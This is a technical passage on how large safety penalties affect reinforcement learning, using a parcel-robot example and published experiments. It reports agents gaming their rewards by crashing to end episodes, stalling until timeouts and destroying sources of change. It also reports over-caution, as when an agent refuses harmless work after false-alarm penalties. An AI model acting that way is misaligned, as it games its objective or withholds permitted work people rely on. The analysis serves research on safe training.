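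Only groups that contain a violation lose their ranking. That is about 8% of groups if one output in a hundred is forbidden, and 57% if one in ten is.

Group normalisation can also cancel a penalty's effect on the policy when violations are rare. Suppose each group consists of eight parcel trips, four by each route. In about 96% of groups the robot never falls, so each short trip gets a normalised reward of +1 and each long one −1. In nearly all the rest, the robot falls on one short trip, which gets −2.65, and the other seven trips get about 0.38, so the short trips average −0.38 and the long ones +0.38. Over many groups, the short route averages about 1.9 more than the long one whatever the value of M, so training favours the short route even at M = 1,000,000, where the long route is optimal.

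Dividing instead by the standard deviation of a large batch keeps the penalty's relative weight, because every group in the batch shares the same divisor. But a single penalty then weakens the signal for every other prompt in the batch. One reward of −1,000 among 1,000 ordinary ones raises the standard deviation to about 32, which shrinks a gap of 0.7 between rewards to 0.02.

Statistics that resist outliers don't fully solve the problem either. *MC-GRPO* (2026) uses the median and the median distance from it. For the eight notes, this preserves a gap of 3.5 between the others but gives the forbidden note an advantage of about −5,000. Li and colleagues prove that choosing a robust centre and a common divisor isn't enough to avoid both problems. Their method also bends extreme values towards a fixed limit before dividing. With the median as the centre and a limit of 1, the forbidden note would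 get an advantage of −2.5 and the others would keep a gap of 1.6. This works like a smooth form of reward clipping, so penalties of 100 and 1,000,000 have nearly the same effect.

### Normalising rewards separately

The ranking disappears because GRPO adds the rewards together before it normalises them. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) instead normalises each reward within its group, adds the results, and then normalises across the batch so that the advantages don't grow with the number of rewards. In the paper's example of two outputs and two pass-or-fail rewards, GRPO gives total scores of 0 and 2 the same advantages as 0 and 1, while GDPO gives 0 and 2 advantages twice as large as those for 0 and 1.

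For the delivery notes, the forbidden content becomes a separate cost of 0 or 1. If the forbidden note would otherwise have scored 0.5, its advantage with equal weights, before the batch step, is about −3.0, and the other notes' advantages range from −1.4 to 1.9. The weight on the cost also has an effect again. In the example with eight parcel trips, a weight above about 64 puts the long route ahead, which no penalty could do when it was added to the reward before normalisation.

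Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on language models with several rewards:

- In tool calling, a model with 1.5 billion parameters reached an average accuracy of 32.8%, against 30.2% with GRPO. The share of correctly formatted outputs rose from 76.3% to 80.7%.
- In mathematics, a model of the same size got 29.4% of the AIME competition problems right, against 23.1%. The share of answers over the length limit fell from 10.8% to 6.5%.
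- Keeping GRPO but dropping the division by the standard deviation gave 29.3% accuracy in tool calling and no correctly formatted outputs at all.

The last result doesn't hold for every kind of reward. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that dropping the division improved results when the rewards were noisy scores from a reward model. The GDPO experiments show that separate normalisation helps with ordinary mixtures of rewards, but they don't test extreme penalties, because none of their rewards was larger than 3 in size. In the same experiments, halving the weight on the length reward had little effect, because brevity was much easier to learn than correctness. Giving the length reward only for correct answers raised a larger model's AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, but also led to more overlong answers.

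*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to adjustable multipliers. If training adds the costs to the reward before normalising, each cost's effective weight is its multiplier times its standard deviation, divided by the standard deviation of the total. Raising one multiplier therefore changes the influence of every other term. On a driving benchmark, separate normalisation raised the overall score from 0.743 to 0.774 in real scenes and from 0.436 to 0.516 in harder synthetic ones. A multiplier method with a critic scored 0.737 in the real scenes and 0.536 in the synthetic ones, so separate normalisation did better than the critic only in the real scenes. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that separate normalisation doesn't exactly preserve the original objective.

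Another way to keep normalisation from cancelling the penalty is to apply the penalty afterwards. In *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control*, Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026) subtract a bounded term for each violation from the normalised advantage, and raise its weight while too few episodes satisfy the constraint. They tested this on a hybrid vehicle whose battery had to end a 3,605-step trip near a set charge. On average, 75.4% of episodes met this requirement, compared with 27.4% for a standard multiplier method. The standard method also differed in relying on a critic over such long episodes, so the extra term may explain only part of the difference.

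### Rounding and overflow

Floating-point formats store a fixed number of significant bits, so the gap between neighbouring representable numbers grows with their size. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that bfloat16 keeps eight significant bits and float16 keeps 11. Float32 keeps 24.

| Format | Gap near 1,000 | Gap near 1,000,000 | Largest number |
|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 0.00006 | 0.0625 | about 3 × 10³⁸ |
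| bfloat16 | 4 | 4,096 | about 3 × 10³⁸ |
| float16 | 0.5 | overflow | 65,504 |

In float32, a difference of 0.19 in task reward is still detectable after adding a penalty of a million. At a penalty of a billion, adjacent float32 values are 64 apart, so adding a task reward of 1 doesn't change the total. In bfloat16, a penalty of 1,000 is enough to lose that reward. This does little harm if the episode is already forbidden, but more when a calculation mixes penalised and ordinary episodes. In the group of eight notes, storing the final advantages in bfloat16 leaves only two different values among the seven ordinary notes.

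Computed variances can be inaccurate even in float32. Suppose all the returns are near −1,000,000 and code computes their variance as the average square minus the square of the average. Both terms are near 10¹², where neighbouring float32 numbers are 65,536 apart, so the result can be off by tens of thousands or even be negative. Subtracting the mean before squaring avoids most of this error.

Developers can prevent most of these problems by keeping rewards and advantages in float32, which needs little extra memory because these values take up far less space than a model's weights. Training code already keeps some sensitive quantities in float32. *Closing the BF16-FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding* (2026) does so for the optimiser's running averages and the log-probabilities, whatever format the rest uses. Recent papers mostly describe rounding problems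 in weights and probabilities rather than rewards. For example, *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) is about weight changes too small for bfloat16 to record.

Such problems give developers a reason to switch to float16, where a large penalty is more dangerous. *Relax* (2026) reports that float16 reduced the average mismatch between log-probabilities in training and in text generation from 0.0122 to 0.0016. But float16 turns a reward of −1,000,000 into minus infinity. The group's mean is then also minus infinity, and subtracting it from the reward gives "not a number" for the forbidden output. One such value in an update can corrupt the whole network. A critic that computes its squared error in float16 overflows at an error of 256.

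Keeping the task reward and the cost in separate channels avoids these limits until the two are combined. A cost of 0 or 1 is exact in all three formats, and the task reward keeps its full precision. The code should multiply the cost by its weight as late as possible and in float32, because subtracting a million times the cost in bfloat16 would bring back the gap of 4,096 between representable values.

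## Idle, evasive and over-cautious policies

Even if a large penalty causes no problems in the critic, the optimiser or the number format, the trained robot may never leave the mailroom. The designer has to change the reward or the building if idling is the highest-scoring policy, but only the training if it missed a better one.

### When idling is optimal

Suppose each useful episode earns 1 and carries an unavoidable one-in-a-million chance of the forbidden outcome, while idling earns 0 and carries no risk. If the penalty for that outcome is M, the expected reward for acting is 1 − M/1,000,000. Raising M from 990,000 to 1,010,000 lowers this from 0.01 to −0.01, which changes the optimal policy from acting in every episode to never acting.

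The parcel robot has a third option, the long route. This route is optimal only if M is high enough to rule out the short route and low enough that delivering is still better than staying put. The short route always has a 1% risk.

| Risk on the long route | Long route beats short above M = | Idling beats long route above M = |
|---|---|---|
| none | 18 | never |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 18 | about 670,000 |
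| 1 in 1,000 | 20 | about 670 |
| 5 in 1,000 | 37 | about 133 |
| 8 in 1,000 | 94 | about 83 |

In the last row, no M makes the long route optimal, because the robot could run the same risk and earn a slightly higher return by taking the short route on 80% of days and idling on the rest. The robot takes the short route until M reaches about 85 and idles above that. A designer who wants a delivery every day may still prefer the long route, but a fixed penalty can't represent that preference.

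### Ending or delaying the episode

When most of the available rewards are negative, an agent can lose less by ending the episode early. Suppose the designer penalizes the robot 1 per step to encourage speed, sets M = 20, and stops each episode after 200 steps. Ignoring discounting, a 40-step delivery scores −39. Rolling into a stairwell five steps away scores −25, so the optimal robot heads for the stairs, though raising M above 34 would make the delivery score higher.

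A very large penalty on something else can bring the problem back. If every scrape against a wall carries a penalty of 1,000, and each delivery involves about two unavoidable scrapes, then at M = 34 the stairs again give a higher return than delivering. Once M passes 195, the best policy is to wait for time to run out.

*Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* reports that a simulated arm ended up hitting a pillar in every episode when collisions ended the episode. The arm may have learned to collide because doing so stopped further penalties. At each step, its reward penalized it for its distance from the goal and added a constant penalty. The paper calls the result a failure to learn. Comparing the return from an immediate collision with the return from reaching the goal would show whether colliding was optimal.

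Because discounting shrinks distant penalties, it also gives an agent a reason to stall. In *Sight Over Site* (2025), a paper on inspection robots, the agent often rotated in place until time ran out, despite a timeout penalty. The researchers added another penalty for staying in a small area for more than three steps.

An agent can also interfere with whatever triggers the penalty. SafeLife is a set of puzzle environments based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on how many live neighbours they have. A SafeLife guide hosted by the experiment-tracking company Weights & Biases warns that a large penalty for changes may cause the kind of damage it was meant to prevent, because the agent can reduce change on the board by destroying the sources of random patterns.

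### Paying for the last bit of safety

If extra care always reduces the risk a little further, a larger penalty M makes the optimal policy take more care. Suppose the robot can inspect its wheels n times before leaving, each inspection lowers its reward by 0.001, and the remaining risk of a fall is 0.00001/n. The number of inspections that maximizes expected reward is then 0.1√M, which is 10 at M = 10,000 and 100 at M = 1,000,000.

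At M = 1,000,000, the 99 inspections after the first reduce the reward per trip by about a tenth of a parcel and prevent about one fall in 100,000 trips. The robot therefore gives up the reward for roughly 10,000 parcels to prevent each fall, which is much less than the penalty the designer set for a fall. Above about M = 11 million, the inspections and remaining risk together outweigh the reward for the parcel, so the robot stays in.

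Idling limits the resources a system devotes to safety only because idling is safe. For a system that controls a reactor's cooling, doing nothing is dangerous. The optimal amount of resources for such a system to devote to safety therefore keeps growing with the penalty M until it reaches everything the system has available.

### False alarms

The program that detects violations can be wrong. Suppose the designer forbids delivery notes that reveal medical details, and a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless notes on pharmacy parcels. With a penalty of M = 1,000, a harmless note on a pharmacy parcel loses 10 on average and earns at most 1. If leaving no note earns 0, the best policy is to leave every pharmacy parcel without one.

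Any M above 100 has this effect. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would raise the limit to 10,000. If the classifier's mistakes depend on a particular word, the policy can learn to avoid that word and keep writing notes, but if they are random, only avoiding the whole category helps. The penalties are particularly misleading when violations are rare. If one pharmacy note in 10,000 is revealing and the classifier catches it, about 99 of every 100 penalties still fall on harmless notes. Language models that refuse harmless requests may have learned from such errors.

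Several small penalties can also add up. In *RLNVR* (2025), a language model lost between 0.1 and 0.3 for each of several faults, such as repetition, low diversity and empty responses, while good outputs typically earned 0.1 to 0.8. The model began to echo its prompts and other familiar text. The researchers cut the penalties by 60–75% and recommend keeping the combined maximum below half the typical positive reward. This limit can't be a general rule, since the parcel robot needs a penalty of 18 times its reward. Echoing also had its own penalty, so it may not have been the highest-scoring policy even before the cut.

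### Infinite penalties and lexical priority

As the penalty M grows without limit, the ranking of policies approaches one in which any reduction in risk outweighs any amount of reward, and reward only breaks ties. Philosophers call this lexical priority, because it works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match. With finitely many policies, a large enough finite M gives this ranking, but no single M works for every problem, because two policies can differ in risk by an arbitrarily small amount.

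Standard expected utility theory excludes lexical priority through its continuity axiom. If A is better than B and B is better than C, the axiom requires some gamble between A and C that is exactly as good as B. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) replaces part of that axiom with a "Safety First" axiom, under which any gamble with a positive chance of the unsafe outcome is worse than every safe option. The paper builds on Hausner's 1954 theorem that preferences without continuity can still take the form of expected utilities, but each utility is a list of numbers compared in order. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) gives algorithms that learn policies for such ordered objectives and applies them to safety constraints.

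The moral case for lexical priority starts from choices without uncertainty. Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, uses the example of killing an innocent person to spare others mild headaches. Many people think no number of headaches could justify this. If each headache adds the same harm, no finite penalty for a death captures that judgement, because enough headaches would outweigh the penalty. *Modeling the precautionary principle with lexical utilities* applies the same idea to severe environmental harms such as catastrophic climate change.

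Making the penalty infinite doesn't work. Smith describes a doctor who must choose between three drugs that cure a fatal disease but have a 20%, a 1% and a one-in-100-million chance of killing the patient. With an infinite penalty for death, all three have an expected value of minus infinity, so a doctor who maximizes expected value may choose any of them. A reward of minus infinity in a program has the same flaw. A doctor who compares risk first and reward second avoids this problem and picks the safest drug.

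Lexical priority still leads to paralysis when every useful action carries some risk. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, notes that nearly any action has a nonzero probability of breaking nearly any rule, so an absolute rule that applies at every nonzero probability forbids almost everything. A court that could never risk punishing an innocent person could never convict anyone. A lexical duty to produce something, such as great art, would absorb every charitable donation, since more money always slightly raises the chance of producing it. Applying absolute rules only when a violation is certain would avoid these results, but the rules would then hardly ever apply.

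Huemer shows that ignoring risks below some threshold, the obvious compromise, can permit two actions separately but forbid them together. A robot allowed to ignore any risk of a fall below one in a million per trip could make ten million trips and cause nearly ten falls on average. A cost limit per delivery has the same problem if the number of deliveries is unlimited. Smith defends a threshold but concedes that it makes the theory unstable, and proposes judging whether a risk is negligible by how abnormal the outcome would be instead of how improbable it is.

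A finite M avoids this paradox because expected penalties add up across trips. An enormous M has a related weakness, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* notes that expected utility may give implausible weight to tiny probabilities of astronomically bad outcomes. For a designer, Huemer's objection seems decisive against zero tolerance wherever the system has to do something useful in an uncertain world. It does not rule out a large finite penalty, as long as the designer has worked out which activities that penalty would stop.

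### Penalties that stop exploration

An agent can also end up idle when a safe and useful policy exists. Suppose an untrained robot that leaves the mailroom falls down the stairs 30% of the time and reaches the desk 1% of the time, earning an average reward of 0.5 when it does. If M is the penalty for a fall, leaving scores 0.005 − 0.3M on average, which is worse than staying for any M above about 0.02. But M must exceed 18 to rule out the short route, so even a well-chosen penalty initially trains the robot to stay in the mailroom.

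The outcome depends on whether the robot learns to avoid the door before it stops going out. At M = 36, it may learn this in time. At M = 1,000,000, with plain gradient updates and the same learning rate, one update can make going out so unlikely that the robot collects no more evidence.

*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this kind of failure in a small grid world. An agent had to cross an island to reach a goal, and entering the water brought a heavy penalty and ended the episode. The researchers used four layouts so that the agent couldn't memorise one path. An ordinary DQN explored at first, then moved back and forth between two or three squares near the start until the 100-step limit. Its value estimates were low for nearly every square, including safe ones.

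The agent then received one more input, the distance to the nearest water, and learned to reach the goal under the same reward. Since the reward allowed this better policy, the first agent's caution was a training failure. Restarting the ordinary network during training, a known remedy for overreaction to early experience, caused many more failures and did little to improve performance.

Their other example is harder to interpret. A simulated hand had to turn a pen without dropping it, and with a limit of 0.01 drops per episode the trained hand didn't move at all. Mani and colleagues call this a local optimum, and it may be one, but they don't show that any policy could turn the pen and stay within that limit.

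Language-model agents can become idle because doing nothing is optimal or because training stalls before they learn to do useful work. In experiments in *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026), agents trained only on penalties had zero task success in every run, as expected, because doing nothing avoids every penalty. Adding a reward for success makes useful work optimal, but training can still stall on hard tasks. If every attempt in a group fails, all of them get the same success reward, so only the penalties affect the update, which favours doing less.

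Li and Shi therefore add credit for the compliant action and a few demonstrations of it, normalise the two signals separately, and phase out the extra signals once the agent reliably complies. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 0.66 destructive actions per episode, compared with 3.71 when trained on success alone. It also took about 13 productive actions per episode instead of 4, so it hadn't become passive. Both versions solved only about a tenth of the tasks, so the results are better evidence about harm than about performance.

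### Invalid actions and masks

Huang and Ontañón (2020) tested penalty size directly in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*. Their agent played a simplified strategy game in which a worker earned 1 for harvesting a resource and 1 for bringing it back. Most of the commands available to the agent were invalid, for example because they addressed an empty square. They trained PPO for 500,000 steps with a penalty of 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 for each invalid command, and averaged four runs per setting. They compared this with masking, which stops the agent from choosing units it can't command or attack.

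| Map | Penalty 0 | Penalty 0.01 | Penalty 0.1 | Penalty 1 | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 30.25 | 40 | 30 | 0 | 40 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| 16 × 16 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 40 |
| 24 × 24 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 40 |

An agent that harvests using only valid commands never incurs the penalty, so harvesting is optimal in every column. The zero for a penalty of 1 on the smallest map is therefore a training failure. Those agents had stopped issuing commands to invalid units but had also stopped earning any reward. The code may have worsened this by rescaling rewards according to the spread of returns, since frequent penalties would then have shrunk the harvest rewards.

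Penalty size explains the agents' failures only on the smallest map. On the larger maps, agents failed even with no penalty, because they rarely found a valid command. A random choice of unit is valid 12.5% of the time on the smallest map and 0.3% of the time on the largest.

Masking replaces the network's score for each invalid action with something like −100,000,000 before the softmax. This large number is harmless because it is a constant and passes no gradient back to the network, whereas a penalty in the reward multiplies the gradient.

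*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) explains why training without masks can suppress valid actions. The action "descend the stairs" is essential at a staircase but useless almost everywhere else in a dungeon. Training lowers its probability in the places the agent visits, and because the policy shares parameters across states, the probability also falls at staircases the agent hasn't reached. In the survival game Craftax, the probability of descending at a staircase fell from about 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames, and stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million.

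The experiments didn't vary the size of a penalty, but in the theorem the rate of suppression is proportional to how much worse than average the invalid action looks, so a large M should speed up suppression. The agents eventually recovered much of the loss. With the largest network, the final return was 43.9 without masks and 45.6 with them.

Agents trained with masks can also perform badly without them. When Zabounidis and colleagues removed the masks after training, the return fell to −0.9, because the agent had never learned which actions were valid. Huang and Ontañón's agents did better, keeping between 17 and 34 of their 40 points. Training the network to also predict which actions were valid, then using its predictions as the mask, gave a return of 43.2 in Craftax. For the parcel robot, a mask could block the move through the stairwell door, but it couldn't stop a wheel from slipping.

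### The SafeLife penalty sweep

SafeLife tests whether agents avoid side effects that nobody has listed in advance. The nonprofit Partnership on AI describes baseline agents trained with PPO and scored on 100 fixed levels per task. Their penalty applied whenever a cell changed from its starting state, which the organisation calls an easy but poor measure of side effects. Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* reports the effect of varying the penalty coefficient λ. The overall score rewarded task performance and speed and subtracted 200 times the side effects, so an agent that did nothing scored about zero.

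- When agents had to remove patterns, λ made little difference up to about 0.35. Above that, performance collapsed, and side effects fell to near zero only afterwards, so no setting gave both.
- When agents had to create patterns, every agent in the sweep scored below zero, so doing nothing would have been better.
- When agents had to find an exit, larger penalties reduced side effects somewhat, but no agent reliably learned to walk through the robust patterns instead of the fragile ones.

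The sweep doesn't show why performance collapsed in the first task. If the penalty also counted the cells that the agent had to clear, idling could have been optimal above some λ. If it left those cells out, careful removal would have scored better than idling, and the agent must have failed to learn it. Computing the optimal policy for a small level at λ = 0.3 and λ = 0.4 would help settle this.

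In later tests, the best penalty size depended on the task. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) varied the weight of a penalty on actions that a safety filter had to correct. In a navigation task where an obstacle always stood between the start and the goal, a low weight gave the best convergence. A simulated quadrotor needed higher weights, while a pendulum and an energy-management task worked with every weight tested.

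### Lowering the penalty until the agent acts

One proposal for limiting side effects is to start with a penalty so large that the agent does nothing, then lower it in steps until the agent does something useful. The designer then finds the most cautious useful policies first. This requires a penalty that is zero for inaction. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) uses such a penalty. It gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals, estimates how much each action would change its ability to achieve them compared with doing nothing, and subtracts λ times the average change from the reward.

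For the parcel robot with a one-in-a-million risk on the long route, the method works well. If the designer starts at M = 10,000,000 and halves it each time, the robot first moves at 625,000, and it takes the long route. With a risk of 5 in 1,000, the useful range of M is only 37 to 133. A designer who divides by ten each time could go from 1,000, where the robot idles, to 100, where it takes the long route, but one who starts at 3,000 would skip the range by going from 300 to 30 and get the short route. With a risk of 8 in 1,000, the robot goes straight from idling to the short route whatever the step size. SafeLife's pattern-removal task may be similar, since it had no good setting.

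The method also assumes that training finds the optimal policy at each penalty value. An agent that has learned to idle collects little new experience, so it may keep idling long after a lower penalty has made work worthwhile. The designer would then lower the penalty too far. Training a fresh agent at each value avoids this but takes more computation. The trials should be run in a simulator because the first active policy may be dangerous.

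### Telling an idle optimum from a stuck search

An idle robot may also be doing what its designer wants. If a fall could kill someone on the stairs, the designer may prefer no deliveries to one death in a million trips, and the right response is to put a gate across the stairwell. Weights & Biases makes a similar point about SafeLife's pattern-creation task, where a safe agent may have to leave the task unfinished.

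Low reward is weak evidence of too much caution. On the hardest button-pressing task in the tests by Bethell and colleagues, an agent with an ordinary cost critic earned an average reward of 2.48, while their less conservative method earned 7.69. The cost limit was 5, and the first agent's average cost was 4.04, while their method's was 6.32. The first agent's low reward made it look over-cautious, but it was the only one of the five tested that met the limit on average.

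A drop in violations is weak evidence that the agent has learned the intended precaution. When Dong and colleagues multiplied the negative rewards for their language-model agents, violations fell in some cases, but the agents didn't check for hidden dangers more often.

The quickest check is to calculate the score of a known useful policy under the actual reward and compare it with the score for idling. If no such policy is available, the designer can build a small version of the task, such as a ten-by-ten floor plan with the same slip rate, penalty and discount factor, and solve it exactly. If the optimal policy in this version idles, the reward is the likely cause. If it makes deliveries, the designer should examine training next, although a small model can leave out risks that matter in the full task.

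Another check is to restart training with the same penalty from a safe, competent policy, perhaps one copied from demonstrations. If the robot keeps delivering and scores better than idling, the original run was stuck on a worse policy. If it returns to idling in the mailroom, idling may be optimal, but noisy gradients or a poor critic could also have pulled it away from a better policy. The designer therefore still has to compare the scores of the two policies.

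Comparing delivering with idling takes many samples when the risk is tiny. With a risk of around one in a million and a penalty M near 670,000, a small error in the estimated risk is enough to change which option appears better. Estimating the risk to within 10% by plain sampling takes about 100 million deliveries.

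## Exact penalties

An exact penalty gives the constrained solution at a finite coefficient, which the quadratic penalty failed to do in the toy problem with two unknowns. Replacing ρx1²/2 with c|x1| gives

(x1 − 1)²/2 + (x2 − 1)²/2 + c|x1|

This is lowest at x1 = 1 − c when c is below 1, and at x1 = 0, with no error, when c is 1 or more. The threshold value of c, 1, equals the multiplier.

The quadratic penalty's slope shrinks towards zero near the boundary, but the slope of c|x1| keeps a magnitude of c right up to x1 = 0, where the original objective's slope has magnitude 1. *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods* extends this into a proof that an exact penalty on an equality constraint must have a kink. A smooth penalty that is lowest where the constraint holds has zero slope there, so the constrained solution could minimise the penalised objective only if the original objective were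 also flat at that point, which it usually isn't.

### The theorem and its conditions

According to the theorem in the textbook chapter, a strict local minimum of the constrained problem is also a local minimum of the objective plus c times the total violation, for every c above the largest multiplier. The theorem assumes that the usual first-order conditions hold at that point with finite multipliers. In the chapter's example of minimising x1 + x2 on a circle, the multiplier has size 0.5, so any c above 0.5 puts the minimum exactly at (−1, −1). The minimum of the quadratic penalty function only approaches that point as ρ grows.

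A penalty can be exact only if the constraints have Lagrange multipliers. For example, the problem of minimising x subject to x² = 0 has no multiplier. The only permitted point is 0, but x + c·x² is lowest at x = −1/(2c), so no finite c gives the right answer. The penalty c·|x| for the equivalent constraint x = 0 has a kink at 0 that would hold the minimum there once c is greater than 1, but squaring the constraint removes that kink.

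The theorem also holds only locally. Another problem in the chapter is to minimise −5x1² + x2² subject to x1 = 1. The solution is (1, 0), with a multiplier of size 10. At c = 11, the penalised objective has a local minimum there, but it falls without limit once x1 exceeds 1.1, because −5x1² outgrows 11|x1 − 1|. Raising c to 100 moves this threshold to x1 = 10. On problems like this, a coefficient well above the multiplier helps because a search can start further from the solution and still find it.

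### What the kink costs

Gradient descent with a fixed step size never settles at a kink. In the toy problem with c = 2 and a step size of 0.1, each step lowers a small positive x1 by about 0.1 and raises a small negative x1 by about 0.3, so x1 keeps bouncing between roughly −0.1 and 0.3. At c = 1,000, x1 ends up jumping between about −52 and 54.

Keeping x1 within 0.001 of zero requires a step size of about 0.0003 at c = 2 and about 0.000001 at c = 1,000. With the smaller step size, x2 needs about 6.9 million steps to cut its error by a factor of 1,000, as many as with a quadratic penalty at ρ = 999,999. An exact penalty that is too large can therefore converge as slowly as an ill-conditioned quadratic penalty.

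Shrinking the steps during training avoids most of this delay. At a step size of 0.1, x2 needs only about 66 steps, and smaller steps can then settle x1. But in a neural network, the jumps in one direction would disturb everything else that depends on the same parameters. The textbook chapter recommends solving, at each step, a small approximate problem that keeps the kink. Ramirez and colleagues consider closely related methods too computationally demanding for large networks.

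### Weighting the cost or weighting the excess

People use the word "penalty" both for a weight on the cost itself and for a weight on its excess over the limit. The parcel robot shows why the difference matters. Suppose the limit is one fall per thousand trips, and q is the share of trips on the short route. Weighting only the excess gives

0.67 + 0.18q − c·max(0, 0.01q − 0.001)

For every c above 18, the best q is exactly 0.1, the policy that no fixed M could single out.

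A large c still makes this policy hard to find. Suppose a softmax parameter θ sets q, and training uses plain gradient steps with a step size of 1. At c = 36, each step near the limit moves θ up or down by about 0.016, and q stays within about 0.002 of 0.1. At c = 1,000,000, the first step from just above the limit lowers θ by about 900. The short route then becomes so improbable that the gradient vanishes, and the robot takes the long route from then on.

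Ramirez and colleagues give an example in which no fixed weight on the cost works. The task is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε, where ε is between 0 and 1. Since cos x falls as x grows, the solution is the largest permitted x, arcsin ε. With a weight w on the cost, the objective becomes cos x + w·sin x, which is concave on this interval, so its minimum is at an endpoint. The minimum is at π/2 if w is below 1, which violates the constraint, and at 0 if w is above 1, where cos x is largest. At w = 1, the two endpoints tie.

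Penalizing the excess with a weight c solves the problem. For ε = 0.5, cos x + c·max(0, sin x − 0.5) is lowest at the right answer, π/6, for every c above about 1.73. The multiplier is only 0.58, and for c between 0.58 and 1.73, π/6 is a local minimum but not the global one.

This example supports the first of three arguments that Ramirez and colleagues make against fixed weights for non-negotiable requirements:

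- In a non-convex problem, there may be no weight that gives the constrained solution.
- A weight sets a trade-off instead of a level, so finding an acceptable one often takes many training runs.
- A weight turns a requirement into something that training can trade away, and lowering the weight can pass for ordinary tuning.

They exempt classical penalty methods, which penalise violations instead of the constraint function itself.

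The two kinds of weight coincide when the limit is zero and the cost can't be negative, as with the robot's reward penalty. With ε = 0 in the cosine example, the answer is x = 0, and every weight above 1 gives it. A fixed penalty is therefore better suited to ensuring that something never happens than to keeping it rare. When the limit is zero, the first argument loses most of its force, and the second is weaker because any sufficiently large weight gives the right optimum. The third still applies, since someone could lower the robot's M from 36 to 15 as a tuning change, which would make the short route optimal again.

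### How hard the weight is to tune

Ramirez and colleagues took seven runs to find a penalty weight that left about half of a network's parameters active, which shows how indirectly the weight controls the result. A weight of 0.001 left 84.5% of the parameters active, a weight of 1 left 25.3%, and the final weight of 0.221 left 50.5%. Training accuracy was at least 99.96% in every run, so setting the weight too high barely affected it on this task.

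In their other experiment, they trained a simple classifier on 400 points and required its average predicted probability for one class to be at least 70%. They tried 20 values from 0 to 100 as fixed weights, then the same 20 as step sizes for an adjustable multiplier. None of the weights came within one percentage point of the target. A weight of 1 gave 54%, and the next value, 2.15, gave 75%. Fifteen of the step sizes hit the target, with an accuracy of 84%, compared with 74% for the closest weight.

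Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer grid might contain a weight that works. The multiplier settled at 1.83, between the two values. They didn't test an exact penalty, which would weight only the shortfall below 70%. The theorem implies that every coefficient above 1.83 should make the same solution at least a local minimum, and six of the 20 values are above 1.83.

### P3O

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build a penalty on the excess into PPO. Their algorithm, P3O, runs the current policy for a batch of episodes and uses separate critics to estimate the reward advantage A_R and the cost advantage A_C of each action. It then adjusts the policy to minimise

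−E[r·A_R] + κ·max(0, E[r·A_C] + (1 − γ)(K − d))

Here r is an action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, K is the old policy's expected cost, and κ is the exact-penalty coefficient. The expression inside the max predicts the excess after the update, up to a constant factor. If the prediction is below zero, the penalty vanishes and the update is ordinary PPO. Each additional constraint adds a max term. As in PPO, clipping removes the incentive to move r outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2, and the update stops once the KL divergence between the old and new policies reaches 0.01.

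According to the paper's first theorem, the penalised and constrained problems have the same solutions if κ is at least the largest multiplier. The proof assumes that the constrained solution also minimises the objective plus the constraint weighted by its multiplier. This assumption fails in the cosine example with ε = 0.5. A κ of 1 exceeds the multiplier of 0.58, but the penalised objective is lower at π/2 (0.5) than at the right answer (0.87). As with linear penalties in general, the assumption is safe for finite tasks with unrestricted policies but not for neural networks.

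The second theorem gives a reason to keep κ small. P3O evaluates the new policy on states that the old policy visited, and the worst-case error from this grows in proportion to κ√δ, where δ is the KL divergence between the two policies. Raising κ from 20 to 2,000,000 multiplies this worst-case error by about 100,000, and δ would have to be about ten billion times smaller to compensate.

Zhang and colleagues suggest either raising κ at every gradient step, up to a cap, or normalising the advantages and fixing κ at 20 for every task. If normalisation divides each advantage by its own standard deviation, the effective penalty coefficient is 20 times the ratio of the reward advantage's standard deviation to the cost advantage's. Setting κ to 20 could therefore give an effective coefficient of 2 in one task and 2,000 in another.

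P3O was tested over five runs per task. In one task, a simulated four-legged robot earned rewards for running in a circle while staying inside a narrow strip, and its average cost was 46, below the limit of 50. In another, with apples to collect and bombs to avoid, the average cost was 0.51, just above the limit of 0.5. P3O earned more reward than the three other constrained methods on both tasks. In a navigation task with two kinds of obstacle, penalising both kept both costs within their limits, while penalising only one left the other cost above its limit. The results were stable over a wide range of κ, though the normalisation makes it hard to convert that range to penalties on an unscaled reward.

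### IP3O

P3O's penalty switches on abruptly at the limit. In *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey replace the max with a smooth curve. If x is the predicted excess, the penalty is ηx above the limit and ηα(e^(x/α) − 1) below it. Its slope below the limit is ηe^(x/α), so the pressure to reduce costs grows as the policy approaches the limit. The algorithm's name, Incrementally Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization (IP3O), refers to this growth. η itself doesn't rise during training.

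With α = 0.5, the slope is 14% of its full value one unit below the limit and 0.2% three units below. On a task with a limit of 25, the build-up is therefore confined to the last few units.

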